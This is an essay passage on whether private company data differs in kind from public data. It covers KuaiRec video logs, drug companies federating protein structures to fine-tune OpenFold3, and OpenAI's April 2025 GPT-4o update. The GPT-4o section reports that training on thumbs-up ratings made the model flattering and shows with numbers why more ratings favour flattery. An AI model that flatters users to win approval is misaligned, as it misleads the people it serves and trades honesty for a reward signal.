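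- KuaiRec (2022) comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. It covers only 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, but it records the reactions of nearly every user to nearly every video, so 99.6% of the possible pairs are present.

KuaiRec has about 4.7 million user-video pairs, a thousandth of Yambda's total. Researchers can still use it, unlike Yambda, to study how users respond to videos that a recommender would never have shown them. The evidence from recommendations favours a difference in kind, but the difference is between logs with and without deliberate variation, and some logs with deliberate variation are public. Companies chose to release these logs and selected the few weeks and products they cover.

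### Drug companies' protein structures

AlphaFold and similar programs were trained on the Protein Data Bank, which has more than 200,000 public structures. Drug companies have their own structures, which typically show a protein with a candidate drug attached. They often determine the structure of the same protein many times with slightly different molecules, and keep the results private for commercial reasons.

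AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began a project in 2025 to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, on such structures. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October. The software firm Apheris runs the training so that each company's structures stay on its own computers, and only changes to the model's weights are sent back to be combined. The companies planned to use several thousand structures.

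This is close to an ideal test because the private dataset is so small. If the companies contribute 5,000 structures, they add about 2% to the public collection. With a slope of 0.25, 2% more data of the same kind would reduce the removable error by only half a percent, since 1.02^(−0.25) ≈ 0.995. A clear improvement would therefore be strong evidence that the company data differs in kind, provided the companies also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 public structures of proteins with drug-like molecules. Without that control, the improvement might only show that specialised training helps.

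There is already some reason to expect a difference in kind. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues assembled 2,600 public structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all released after the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs did well when a test structure resembled something in the training data and much worse when it didn't. A drug company working on new chemistry is often in the second situation, and a thousand more structures of familiar molecules would help it little. Private data could fill this gap, but the test used only public structures and so doesn't show that it does.

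### The GPT-4o update

Where company data differs in kind, the difference has so far mostly favoured the company, but OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that it can also work against the company. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

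Suppose 80% of ratings for a flattering reply are thumbs up, compared with 70% for a frank one. With 100 ratings of each, the frank reply would come out ahead by chance about one time in twenty. With 10,000 of each, the flattering reply would almost always win. If the aim is to serve the user well, and the frank reply does that better, more ratings make the wrong choice more certain. The error comes from what a thumbs-up measures, so it is part of the floor of the curve, the error that more ratings can't remove.

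The product also shapes the ratings. People can rate only the replies that the current model gives them, and most don't rate any. After an update, ratings come from conversations with the new model, and perhaps from a different mix of people if some users enjoy the flattery and others leave. A fixed research dataset doesn't change with the product, so it is less current but easier to check.

Public votes can have the same flaw as private ratings, because visitors to Chatbot Arena also choose the answer they like better, and they may also like to hear that they are right. If OpenAI correctly identified the ratings as one of the causes, the case is therefore evidence that interaction data differs in kind from labelled examples, whoever holds it.

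The warning that OpenAI needed came from a much smaller source, some of its expert testers, who said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests and the trial with users looked good, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.
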